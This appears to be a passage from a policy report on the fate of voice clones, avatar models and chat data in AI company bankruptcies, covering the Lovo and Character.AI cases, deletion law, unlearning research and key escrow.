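A few years earlier, anonymous clients had hired the two actors through Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers, paying Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400. The actors alleged that the clients were working for Lovo. One client told Lehrman that the recordings were for academic research, and Sage understood that hers were of test scripts for radio advertisements. The actors alleged that Lovo then sold clones of their voices under the invented names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. Lehrman recognised his voice on a podcast about the danger AI poses to Hollywood.

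In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken let part of the case, Lehrman v. Lovo, go ahead. These claims survived:

- breach of contract, because the actors said Lovo had used the recordings for purposes they had not agreed to
- violation of New York's civil rights law, which restricts commercial use of a person's voice without written consent
- deceptive business practices and false advertising under New York's consumer law
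- a narrow copyright claim about Lovo's use of original recordings

Oetken dismissed the trademark claims. He also rejected the argument that the clones' speech infringed copyright in the recordings, because that copyright covers the recorded sounds and not new sounds that imitate them. The ruling gives people whose voices are cloned a way to sue the cloning company, even if they were never its customers. But the claims concerned how Lovo had obtained and used the voices, so the ruling did not settle how it had to store them or what it had to do with them if the business failed.

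Lovo filed for Chapter 7 on 27 May 2026, which automatically paused the suit. The pause normally lasts until the bankruptcy closes, but Lehrman and Sage could ask the judge to lift it sooner, for instance to seek money from an insurer or an order to delete the clones of their voices. Chapter 7 does not cancel a company's debts as it can a person's, so the actors could also resume the suit afterwards, though Lovo would then have no staff and probably no money.

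#### When nobody buys the models

Lawyers call a Chapter 7 case "no-asset" when the trustee finds nothing worth selling for the unsecured creditors. The trustee reports this to the court and the case closes, often within months. A company in a no-asset case may still have user data on its servers.

Lovo's voice models would be hard to sell. A court can let a buyer take them free of Lovo's old debts, but a buyer who kept selling Lehrman's voice would commit a new violation. The trustee therefore has little to gain from trying to sell the models, and does not appear to have announced their sale or deletion.

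Section 554 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee abandon property that is burdensome or of little value to the estate. When the case closes, any property that the company listed in its court papers and the trustee has not dealt with goes back to the company, while unlisted property stays in the estate, which nobody manages any more. Either way, no one has an obvious duty to look after the voice models day to day.

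The privacy rule in section 363(b)(1) applies when a trustee sells or leases personal information, but not when the trustee abandons it. A trustee may therefore have to wait for a consumer privacy ombudsman's advice before selling the data, but can abandon it without that review if no one buys it.

When a bankrupt company stops paying for storage, its cloud provider usually deletes the data after a few months, so many abandoned models probably disappear. But nobody confirms the deletion to the people whose voices or faces were modeled, and copies may survive on a former engineer's laptop or with a supplier. Someone who had banked their voice with the company would lose it in the deletion, possibly without warning.

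Congress has dealt with this problem for hospitals and clinics, but no equivalent rule covers voice and face models. Under section 351 of the Bankruptcy Code, a trustee who cannot afford to store patient records must advertise for a year, try to contact each patient and offer unclaimed records to federal agencies. The trustee must then destroy whatever is left so that nobody can retrieve it.

State regulators might persuade a judge to impose something similar. In Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a trustee could not abandon a site contaminated with toxic waste if doing so would violate state laws that protect public health or safety from identified hazards. An attorney general could argue that a library of usable voice clones is also a hazard, and that Illinois's law requiring companies to destroy biometric data is a law of that kind. The comparison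 is a stretch, because the Court was concerned with physical danger. A state would also have to notice the bankruptcy case before it closed.

### Character.AI

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. It has about 12 million monthly users, who typically spend two hours a day on the platform. At least seven families have sued the company over suicides or other mental health harms. Before its bankruptcy, it was looking for a buyer. Its banker approached 28 candidates and got one unusable offer, and attributed this to the lawsuits and regulators (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*).

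The company filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

#### The states' conditions and the ombudsman

On 14 October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that a buyer of the app or its data would have to meet nine conditions. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) lists some of them. A buyer would have to check users' ages effectively and remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers. It could not train models on chats beyond what users had agreed to, and it would have to apply a user's refusal of targeted advertising to the whole account, not just one device.

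The condition on training would also suit a cloning company, because a customer who agreed to have an avatar made has not necessarily agreed to help train the next owner's general model.

On 27 October the US Trustee asked the court for an ombudsman. According to Smalley, the Trustee complained that the privacy policy was "ambiguous" and that a Character.AI chatbot, when asked, told users it would share nothing without their explicit permission. Because the current policy dated only from July, the Trustee also wanted the company to produce earlier versions and explain how it had told users about changes. Those earlier versions would matter much less under Judge Walsh's reading of the statute in the 23andMe case.

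Character.AI replied that its policy already allowed the transfer. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), which cites MLex. He also indicated he would overrule the states' objections to the auction rules, and he approved the rules on 4 November.

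By 18 November Shannon had ordered the appointment after all, which the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) attributes to pressure from the states. The US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist, to review any sale involving accounts, chats, sensitive personal information or AI assets. She had 19 days before the sale hearing, more than the seven-day legal minimum but short for a platform of this size.

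#### The buyers

Disney made the opening bid of $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims. The licence does not include the app. The states objected to it on 11 November.

On 14 November the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for everything else, at $10 million in cash plus the assumption of some liabilities. The LLC had existed for one day. The schedule of assets covered the apps, all AI models and weights, users' account information and chats, advertising data and the brand, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026).

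The standard contract for bidders contained none of the states' nine conditions, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November has more about privacy, but only on the seller's side. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, explains the main terms:

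- Character.AI makes promises about users' consent, age checks and minors, and these expire when the sale closes.
- The court's order must allow the data to move without anyone's further consent.
- The order must protect the buyer from liability for users' earlier interactions with the chatbots.
- The order must not impose duties that the buyer has not accepted.

The buyer promises no privacy or safety rules of its own for the period after closing.

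On 20 November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the US Trustee and the ombudsman also objected to the choice of bidder, but withdrew their objections after the company disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bidder. On 24 November Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, which let it open the auction but left undecided whether the data could be sold.

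The bankruptcy auction raised the price of Character.AI. Smirks and Pangs won the platform, the models and 21 million accounts for $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, puts the total at more than $32 million with other consideration. Disney won its licence at $20 million. Immersive Holdings is the backup bidder for the platform.

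Both deals need Shannon's approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and his ruling is pending. The company hopes to close them around 31 December.

#### The case for the sale

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denies that it is selling to a data buyer. It argues that Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running and needs the data so that users can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The company also says that the buyer is committed to its safety and privacy standards, and that no under-18 accounts will transfer.

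This argument is stronger than the headlines about auctioned chats suggest. Many users would presumably be upset to lose their characters, and after 28 approaches the company could not count on finding a better owner. The proceeds also go to creditors, who may include people the company harmed. Users who dislike the buyer can delete their accounts or export their data before the sale, as the company reminded them when it filed.

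The company also has a fair point about its policy, because a promise not to sell data is compatible with a merger clause, and a user who read the whole policy would have found both.

#### The case against it

The states rely on the policy's simpler statement, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the sale illegal under federal and California law. The states also stress how intimate the data is. Users discussed self-harm and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists, and their chats come with IP addresses and, for some users, risk scores the company assigned.

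The states' best argument is that if Smirks and Pangs means to keep the company's standards, it loses little by promising to in the contract. TTAM made such promises when it bought 23andMe. Smirks and Pangs has instead asked for an order that imposes only the duties it has accepted. The states say it would not have to honour requests to delete data.

The contract does not oblige the buyer to delete anything, but privacy statutes such as the CCPA may. Users in states without such laws would have to rely on the old privacy policy. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Smalley that the policy would bind the buyer, but the contract was drafted to leave the buyer with as few inherited duties as possible. The sale order could settle whether the policy binds the buyer.

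The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, according to Rijo (2026) in *What the therapist bot heard*. The company answered that this buyer will run the app, but that does not address a resale in two years, which the contract does not appear to restrict.

In the objection of 20 November, the states asked Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data and also the AI models trained on it, as Jones (2026) explains in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, an opinion piece in favour of pausing the sale. Character.AI says it trains on users' interactions, so leaving out children's chats does not remove whatever its models learned from them. The company told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If so, the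 ombudsman or the court could check which models are affected. They could do the same for Disney's licence, if it covers trained models.

Parrotfield could meet a demand like this more easily for its customers' own clones, because each person's weights and embeddings belong to one customer and the company can leave them out of a sale individually. Its shared generator would raise the same difficulty as Character.AI's models.

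#### Whether voices are part of the sale

In 2024, Character.AI also introduced a feature that let users upload a short clip to give a character a voice, and then one for talking to characters aloud. A clip used this way is a voice model, and the person recorded may be an actor or a friend who has never opened an account.

It is unclear whether the sale includes these voices or recordings of users' calls. Rijo's description of the asset schedule mentions account information and chat content but not voices, and neither the company's announcement nor the reports of the states' objection mention them. The company's argument that users should keep their characters "without interruption" suggests that some voices would have to be transferred, because a character that speaks in an uploaded voice needs the stored clip or something derived from it.

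The omission matters because BIPA's rules on releases and sales could apply to uploaded voices but not to chats. Illinois is one of the states that objected, so its attorney general could raise the point at the hearing. A buyer could avoid the issue by deleting the uploaded voices and letting users choose new ones from a standard set.

### How the three cases compare

| | StoryFile | Lovo | Character.AI |
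|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Filmed interviews | Cloned voices | Chats and account data; possibly voices |
| Who spoke for the people affected | The US Trustee objected to the plan | Two voice actors, until the bankruptcy paused their suit | 42 attorneys general, the US Trustee, an ombudsman and a consumer group |
| What the buyer had to promise | Unclear whether the fail-safe bound Key 7 | No known buyer | No privacy rules after closing, under the contract of 16 November |
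| What happened to unsold data | Unclear | Nothing announced | Under-18 accounts stay with the bankrupt company |

Although the data of Character.AI's users cannot be used to imitate them as directly as a clone can, they got much more help than the people whose data the other two companies held. This was because Character.AI had millions of users, many of them children, and several states were already investigating or suing it. Lehrman and Sage had a lawyer and a judge's ruling in their favour, but the bankruptcy stopped their case. The people in StoryFile's interviews had no comparable group of regulators acting for them, and some were dead.

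Parrotfield would be too small to pay for much scrutiny. Smirks and Pangs is paying about $2 in cash for each of Character.AI's monthly users. At that rate, Parrotfield's 50,000 customers would bring in about $100,000. The price might be higher because subscribers are worth more than free users, but a contested hearing with an ombudsman could still use up most of it.

Sensitive data is hard to exclude from a sale. Character.AI is withholding the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors, but the states suspect that many more children gave a false age, and their chats would be transferred with the adults' data. An avatar company that tried to withhold the models of people who had never agreed to a transfer would have a similar problem, because its records show who opened each account but not always whose face or voice is in it.

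The children's chats are excluded from the sale, so once it closes they will remain with a company that has sold its app and expects to lose most of its staff. Its announcement of the sale gives no date for deleting them. A judge could make deletion a condition of the sale, set a deadline, reserve part of the price to pay for the work, and require a sworn statement when it is done. RadioShack's agreement to destroy its most sensitive records is a precedent for requiring deletion. Without such an order, the data that everyone agreed was too sensitive to sell could end up less protected than the data that was sold.

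## What it takes to delete a voice or face model

A company may have to delete a voice or face model because a customer asks or because a judge orders it to during bankruptcy. Either way, it has to remove the model from several places, some of which it has little control over.

### Four levels of deletion

| Level | How a company deletes it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Source recordings and consent clips | Erase the files | Easy, if the company knows where they all are |
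| Embeddings and per-person weights | Erase a database row or a file | Easy, and no other customer's avatar changes |
| Backups and suppliers' copies | Wait for backups to expire or destroy the key; instruct every supplier | Slow, and partly in other companies' hands |
| Shared base model | Retrain it without the person's recordings, alter it or scrap it | Expensive |

If Anna leaves Parrotfield, the company has to delete her source recordings, embeddings and per-person weights together. It could rebuild the embeddings and weights from the recordings, and it could produce new speech from either the embeddings or the weights. It may want to keep her consent clip as evidence that she agreed, but the clip is also ideal material for a new clone. A written record of who agreed, when and to what would provide much of the same evidence in a dispute. Finished videos pose a similar risk, since ten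 seconds of clean speech can be enough for a clone.

A backup is usually a snapshot of a whole system, and removing one person's files from it is laborious, so most companies let old snapshots expire instead. If Parrotfield's servers fail before then and it restores last month's snapshot, Anna's model comes back unless the company keeps a list of deletions and repeats them after every restoration. Parrotfield's suppliers also have backups.

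Training spreads the influence of each recording across a model's weights, so nobody can find and erase one user's part of a shared base model. OpenAI has promised to delete all data associated with Sora accounts, but it is unclear whether this includes the data's influence on model weights.

### Duties and deadlines

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand erasure on six grounds, which the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists. A departing customer can demand it if the company no longer needs the data, or if the customer has withdrawn the consent that justified the processing and no other legal ground remains. Another ground, unlawful processing, would help someone whose voice an impostor uploaded. The right belongs to the depicted person, so an employee can demand the erasure of an avatar that the employer ordered and wants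 to keep.

In 2025, 32 European regulators asked organisations how they handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations replied. The European Data Protection Board rated overall compliance as average, which may be generous, since most of the evidence was the organisations' own answers. Some organisations had used weak anonymisation instead of deleting data. Organisations also handled backups inconsistently, and the Board suggested that regulators may need to explain what "without undue delay" means for backups.

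California's regulation, reproduced in Prighter's *Requests to Delete*, requires a business to erase the data permanently from its existing systems, "except archived or backup systems", and to tell its service providers to delete their copies. The law firm BCLP reads the exception as letting the business postpone deletion until it next uses the backup for a regular business purpose. On that reading, an unused backup could hold a user's voice model for years.

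A California business may also "deidentify" the data instead of erasing it, which works for a purchase history but hardly for a voice recording. The business can refuse a request if it cannot verify who is asking. The right to deletion covers only information the business collected from the requester, which may exclude a voice that an impostor supplied.

Illinois and Texas set deletion deadlines that apply even if nobody requests deletion. Illinois's BIPA requires a company to publish a retention schedule and limits how long it can keep biometric data to three years from "the individual's last interaction" with the company. Because the limit depends on the individual's interactions rather than the customer's, an employee who recorded her avatar in one afternoon and never dealt with the company again could argue that it must be deleted within three years, even if her employer uses it every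 day.

The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* requires companies to delete biometric identifiers within one year after the purpose for collecting them expires. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is up to $25,000 per violation. But the state's AI exemption removes most voice and face models from this rule. A separate exemption for AI systems that prevent fraud or identity theft may also exempt the face comparison in a consent check.

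| Law | When the company must delete | Backups |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Without undue delay, once one of the six grounds applies | No settled EU-wide practice |
| California | Within 45 days of a verifiable request, or 90 with an extension | Can wait until the company uses them |
| Illinois | When the purpose is met, or three years after the last interaction if that is sooner | No exception in the text |
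| Texas | Within a year after the purpose ends; cloning mostly exempt | No exception in the text |

### Orders to delete models

None of these statutes expressly requires a company to delete a general model that has learned from somebody's data. The FTC has dealt with such models in settlements. Its best-known early case was against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company switched on face recognition automatically for most users and kept the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

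The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in 2021, gave the company 30 days to delete those photos and videos. The company had 90 days to delete the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented to them, along with any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. The order defined biometric information to include voice recordings, so its wording would need little change to suit a cloning company.

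Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said in a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum that Everalbum had to forfeit "the fruits of its deception". Earlier settlements had let companies keep algorithms built on data they should not have had, although Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces algorithm deletion to the Cambridge Analytica case. In 2023 the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its face recognition system and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

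Deleting the whole model avoids the technical problem of removing one person from it, but it can also harm users who consented. Everalbum's order covered models trained partly on consenting users' photos. If a regulator imposed the same terms on Parrotfield's generator, 50,000 avatars would stop working, including any that belonged to people who had lost their own voices. The argument for deleting the model is that a company allowed to keep it would lose little by breaking its promises.

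No FTC order of 2025 or 2026 appears to require a company to delete a face or voice model. The closest case was the FTC's March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its sister company Match Group Americas. In 2014, OkCupid had given nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids the dating companies from misrepresenting their privacy practices but does not require any deletion.

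Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, deleted the photos anyway. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), it certified the deletion to the agency on 7 April and told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. It did not tell Reuters how many models there had been or how long it had used them. Clarifai also assured Trahan's office that it had not shared the data with third parties, but that assurance does not cover the models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company knows whether licensed or derived versions of the models survive.

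More orders like Everalbum's look unlikely for now. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). Customers in Illinois have another route because BIPA lets judges grant injunctions, which could require deletion.

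### Destroying the key

Destroying Anna's encryption key is the only practical way to make her files unreadable in every old snapshot at once. It also makes copies unreadable at suppliers that never received the key, but it works only under certain conditions.

- The company must have encrypted the files before it first stored them. A clip that an engineer copied to a laptop for testing, or that a supplier received unencrypted, is unaffected.
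- Each person needs a separate key. With one key for all customers, the company could delete everybody or nobody.
- No copy of the key may survive. Companies usually store customers' keys in a database, locked with a master key, and that database has backups too. Someone who restores an old one gets Anna's key back along with her files.
- The encryption has to remain unbroken for as long as the files exist, which for a voice means decades.

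The third condition is the easiest to overlook. Parrotfield could meet it by storing customers' keys apart from all other data and keeping backups of them for only a few days. But short-lived backups raise the risk of losing keys by accident, and a customer whose banked voice exists nowhere else would then lose the voice permanently.

NIST, the US standards agency, accepts destroying the encryption key in its guidance on wiping storage media, but warns that the data could be recovered if a copy of the key is kept elsewhere. The EU has no common practice on backups, so a European company that relies on key destruction has a good argument for it but is not using an approved method.

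### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been used to train it. For voice cloning, meeting that definition does little to protect the person whose data is removed. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a speech model on about 50,000 hours of audio, then retrained it from scratch without ten of the speakers. Given a three-second clip of one of the ten, the retrained model imitated the voice almost as well as the original model had. A general model learns how voices work, so it can copy the voices of people who were not in its training data.

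They therefore aimed instead to stop the model from imitating particular people, even when a user supplies a clip of them. Their method uses the fact that the original model speaks in a random voice when it receives text but no clip. For each person to be forgotten, the original model reads a sentence in a random voice, and the new model learns to produce that result when given the same sentence and the person's clip. For everyone else, the new model continues to train on matching the clip.

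A speaker-recognition network scored how closely the output resembled the person in the clip. Two genuine recordings of the same person average 0.66, and recordings of two different people average 0.09. The method lowered the scores of the ten forgotten speakers to 0.169, about what two strangers can score by chance. Other speakers' scores fell only slightly, from 0.649 to 0.631, and the word error rate on their speech rose from 2.1% to 2.5%. In a test with 25 listeners, similarity ratings for forgotten voices dropped from 4.44 to 1.28 out of 5. People whose voices resembled a forgotten speaker's were little affected.

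These results have not transferred well to another system. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, rebuilt the method on F5-TTS, a different open speech model. There, the method needed 430 hours on two graphics processors, erased the targeted voices less completely and damaged other voices more. Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method, TruS, and may not have tuned the older one as carefully as its inventors would.

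TruS suppresses a person's voice without retraining the model. It measures how the model's internal signals for a clip of that person differ from the average for 30 other speakers. While the model is generating speech, TruS cancels the part of the signals that lies along that difference at selected points, and slightly overcorrects. It therefore leaves all other voices unchanged. But the suppressed voices keep almost three quarters of their similarity score, so a listener might still recognise them.

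| Test | Version of the model | Forgotten speakers | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Original | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| | Retrained without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 |
| | Unlearned | 0.169 | 0.631 |
| Lee and colleagues | Original | 0.657 | 0.678 |
| | Unlearned with the 2025 method | 0.510 | 0.549 |
| | TruS | 0.477 | 0.678 |

The scores in the table are comparable only within each test, because the models and recordings differ.

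TruS also has a privacy drawback, because it has to keep an embedding of everyone who has opted out and compare new clips with those embeddings to know whose voice to suppress. Anna would have to leave a voice model with Parrotfield so that the company could refuse to imitate her. Parrotfield would also be using the embedding to recognise her, which brings it under the purpose clauses of biometric laws that its cloning business might otherwise avoid.

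Training a model can leave traces of individual people in it. In a test on speech recognition, not cloning, *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) found that one of a model's middle layers held information about the identity of particular speakers because the model had trained on them. The paper removed those traces by altering the model from its sixth layer. This is relevant to someone who objects to having been in the training data, but it would not stop a cloning model from copying that person's voice from a new clip.

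Deleting the clip, embedding and weights protects a customer like Anna much more than unlearning does. Unlearning can block her voice only in the company's own generator, and a generator whose weights are already public, like ZONOS3-Mini, can still imitate anyone.

### What an auditor can check

An outside auditor can learn a lot about whether a company keeps its deletion promises. The most useful test is to open accounts under invented names, ask the company to delete them, and then search its live systems for the recordings and embeddings. The auditor can also restore an old backup to see whether the deleted accounts come back, read the key service's log of destroyed keys, and compare the list of suppliers with the deletion instructions they received.

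None of these checks can show that no copy exists. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and a log records only copies made through the system that keeps it. If an engineer or a thief downloaded the model three years ago, there may be no record. An auditor can show that the company's known copies are gone and that its deletion procedure works, which is a weaker claim than "we have permanently deleted your data".

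Shared models are even harder to check. Kim and colleagues' model imitated the ten speakers almost as well when it had not been trained on their recordings, so an auditor who has only the finished model could not reliably tell from its imitations whether Anna's recordings had been in the training data. The company's records of the data used in each training run would be better evidence, provided it kept them honestly.

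The FTC enforces deletion by requiring a sworn statement. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in writing under penalty of perjury, and the agency could demand documents, interview staff and pose as a customer. The company also had to report on its compliance after a year, and the FTC promised to publish that report, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. An oath does not prove that no copies remain, but it gives the person who signs it a strong reason to look for them first. Ordinary customers get only an unsworn assurance in an email or a privacy policy, as Tea's users did before their selfies leaked.

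### When a court wants the evidence kept

A court can also order a company not to delete data. The best-known example concerns chat logs, so it applies to voice and face models only by analogy. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to remove. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but a district judge upheld the order. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September, but it still had to keep the data it had already set aside.

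The people whose chats OpenAI kept were not parties to the dispute. Parrotfield could similarly have to keep its customers' voice clones if, for example, narrators sued it for training its generator on their audiobooks and asked the court to preserve every clone as evidence.

Deletion laws allow for such orders. The GDPR excuses a company from erasing data that it needs for legal claims. Its separate exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member state law, so an American court order would not qualify. BIPA makes an exception to its destruction schedule for a warrant or subpoena, and a separate section says that the act does not affect the use of biometric data as evidence.

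The duty to delete conflicts most sharply with the duty to preserve evidence when customers sue over the models themselves. Whether an embedding counts as biometric in Illinois may depend on an expert's test of the stored embeddings, so the customers who most want Parrotfield to destroy their data need it to wait until the test is done. A company that deletes on schedule during such a suit could be penalized for destroying evidence.

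Everalbum's order offers a sensible compromise. It let the company keep material for pending litigation, but the company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. The company then had to delete the material and swear that it had done so within 30 days after the duty to preserve it ended. For voice and face models, a judge could add that only the experts in the case may generate anything from the preserved copies. Unlike a chat log, which does its harm when someone reads it, a voice clone can still produce new speech if it stays connected to the generator.

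### Who pays when the money has run out

A solvent company pays for deletion as a running cost, but the cost for a bankrupt one depends on decisions it made years earlier. If Parrotfield encrypted each customer's model with a separate key, one employee with the right access could make all 50,000 models unreadable in an afternoon by destroying the keys. If it left unencrypted files scattered across servers and suppliers, someone would have to be paid to find them, and the engineers who knew where they were may have left.

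Section 503(b) of the Bankruptcy Code puts the necessary costs of preserving the estate ahead of ordinary creditors' claims. A trustee could argue that deleting dangerous data is one of these costs, but creditors could reply that deletion doesn't preserve the estate. Congress settled the question for failed hospitals and clinics by expressly including the cost of disposing of patient records, but it has not done the same for voice or face models.

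Priority in bankruptcy helps little if the estate is empty or lenders hold collateral over everything in it. The trustee of a company like Lovo, whose cloned voices have no announced buyer, may have no money to delete them. The FTC's orders against Everalbum and OkCupid both require notice within 14 days of a bankruptcy filing. That notice gives the agency time to object to a sale, but it does not set aside money for deletion.

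In practice the bill often falls on the cloud provider, which stores the data unpaid until it closes the account.

A company that cannot pay its staff cannot afford the 430 hours of computing that unlearning takes. Deleting the shared model costs almost nothing, but the model may be the most valuable asset left to sell, so its deletion would leave the creditors with less.

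## Escrow and other proposals

Deletion fails if nobody is left to carry it out, and it harms customers who still need the voice. Escrow could address both problems. An independent third party, the escrow agent, holds an asset and releases it only on agreed conditions, so the company alone cannot lose it, sell it or stop paying for it. The asset may be keys, a copy of the model or money, and each protects customers against different risks.

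### Keys, copies and money

In key escrow, the company keeps the encrypted data and the agent holds the keys to decrypt it. Security experts tend to distrust the idea because of the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government proposed in 1993. Two federal agencies would each have held half of every chip's key, so that police with legal authority could listen to calls. Opposition from industry and civil liberties groups helped end the plan within a few years. An agent working for Parrotfield's customers would do nearly the opposite, by stopping anyone from opening a model without the customer's agreement.

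Software escrow is meant to preserve users' access to software. In the usual set-up, described in Lewis Silkin's *Software escrow*, a developer deposits source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the business using the software if the developer becomes insolvent or stops supporting it. Escode, which sells escrow services, says in *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) that agents now offer the same service for AI model weights.

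Source code alone does not help much when the software runs on the supplier's servers, as Parrotfield's does. SCL's *Making Escrow Work in a SaaS Environment* describes a fix in which a "continuity partner" gets the rights to the code, the hosting and the customers' data, and takes over if the supplier fails. SCL thinks this works but concedes that no real failure had tested it and that its cost limits where it can be used.

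Money can also go into escrow to pay for an orderly shutdown. American rules already require operators of landfills and nuclear power stations to show that they can pay for closing them. A closure fund for an avatar company would cover a few months of servers, letters to customers, and somebody to find and delete the files.

Actors have bargained over similar material, but mostly over how it is used. The 2023 film and television contract of SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, requires consent and payment for digital replicas, and its 2025 video game contract lets performers suspend their consent during a strike. Neither contract made it standard for an independent custodian to hold the files. The talent agency CAA stores scans of clients' faces and bodies and recordings of their voices in its CAA Vault, so a studio that wants them has to ask the client. CAA is not neutral, because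 it earns commission on its clients' work, but its interests mostly match theirs. Parrotfield's subscribers have no comparable agent to hold their voice and face models.

No one appears to have publicly proposed any of these arrangements for consumer voice or face models. StoryFile's promised fail-safe for families came closest, but the company made the promise itself, and it is unclear whether a third party held the interviews.

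### Splitting a key

An agent who holds a whole key can be robbed or bribed. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way around this, in which the owner splits a secret into shares. For example, three people can each hold a share, so that any two of them can rebuild the secret but one alone learns nothing about it.

The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, and each share is the height at some other point. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17.

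Suppose the secret is 7 and the owner picks the slope 5 at random. The line is 7 + 5x, and the shares are:

- at x = 1, 7 + 5 = 12
- at x = 2, 7 + 10 = 17, which leaves 0
- at x = 3, 7 + 15 = 22, which leaves 5

The people with the shares at x = 1 and x = 3 can recover the secret. The line changes by 5 − 12 = −7 between their points, which is the same as 10 modulo 17. That change covers two steps, so the line rises by 5 per step. Going back one step to x = 0 gives the secret, 12 − 5 = 7.

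Somebody who holds only the share 12 at x = 1 cannot narrow down the secret. It could be 3 with a slope of 9, or 4 with a slope of 8, and exactly one slope fits each of the 17 possible secrets, so more computing power would not help. A thief could still try all 17 possibilities, so real systems use a prime number larger than any possible key.

Parrotfield could encrypt Anna's model with its own key, split the key this way, give one share to Anna's phone and one to an agent, and keep one itself.

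| Situation | Who can rebuild the key |
|---|---|
| Anna makes a video | Anna and Parrotfield |
| Anna loses her phone | Parrotfield and the agent, who then issue new shares |
| Parrotfield collapses | Anna and the agent |
| A buyer takes over Parrotfield's servers | Nobody, unless Anna or the agent cooperates |

Anna could also have her model deleted without relying on Parrotfield to destroy the key. If she and the agent destroy their shares, Parrotfield cannot decrypt the model with its single share. As with any key destruction, this fails if Parrotfield kept the whole key or an unencrypted copy of the model.

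### World's iris codes

The largest practical use of split biometric data is probably World (formerly Worldcoin), which photographs people's irises to make sure nobody signs up twice. It turns each iris image into a 12,800-bit code and compares it with every code already stored.

*Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes how three parties can make this comparison without any of them seeing a code. Each party holds one share of every stored code and receives one share of the new one. To compare two codes, the system multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. For a whole code, the parties exchange no more data than they would for a single multiplication. In tests with eight high-end Nvidia processors per party, the system made 4.29 billion comparisons a second.

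The design assumes that the parties follow the protocol and that no two of them pool their shares, since two could rebuild the codes. Its security therefore depends on who runs the computers as well as on the mathematics. World's first version used two nodes and its second used three, according to Least Authority's *World* (2024), a note by the firm that audited both. In 2024 the Worldcoin Foundation announced that it had moved its iris codes to the split system and deleted the old store. By 2025 the blockchain company Nethermind and universities in Germany, South Korea and California ran the system, and World ran none of the nodes, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*.

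Regulators have not accepted that splitting the data puts it outside their authority. Bavaria's data protection authority found in December 2024 that World's procedure broke the GDPR, and ordered it to start deleting data. According to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*, World's privacy chief replied that the decision concerned an old, discontinued process. World appealed and asked whether its technology meets the EU's definition of anonymisation. If it wins, users would lose the right to have that data erased, because the right to erasure does not cover anonymous data.

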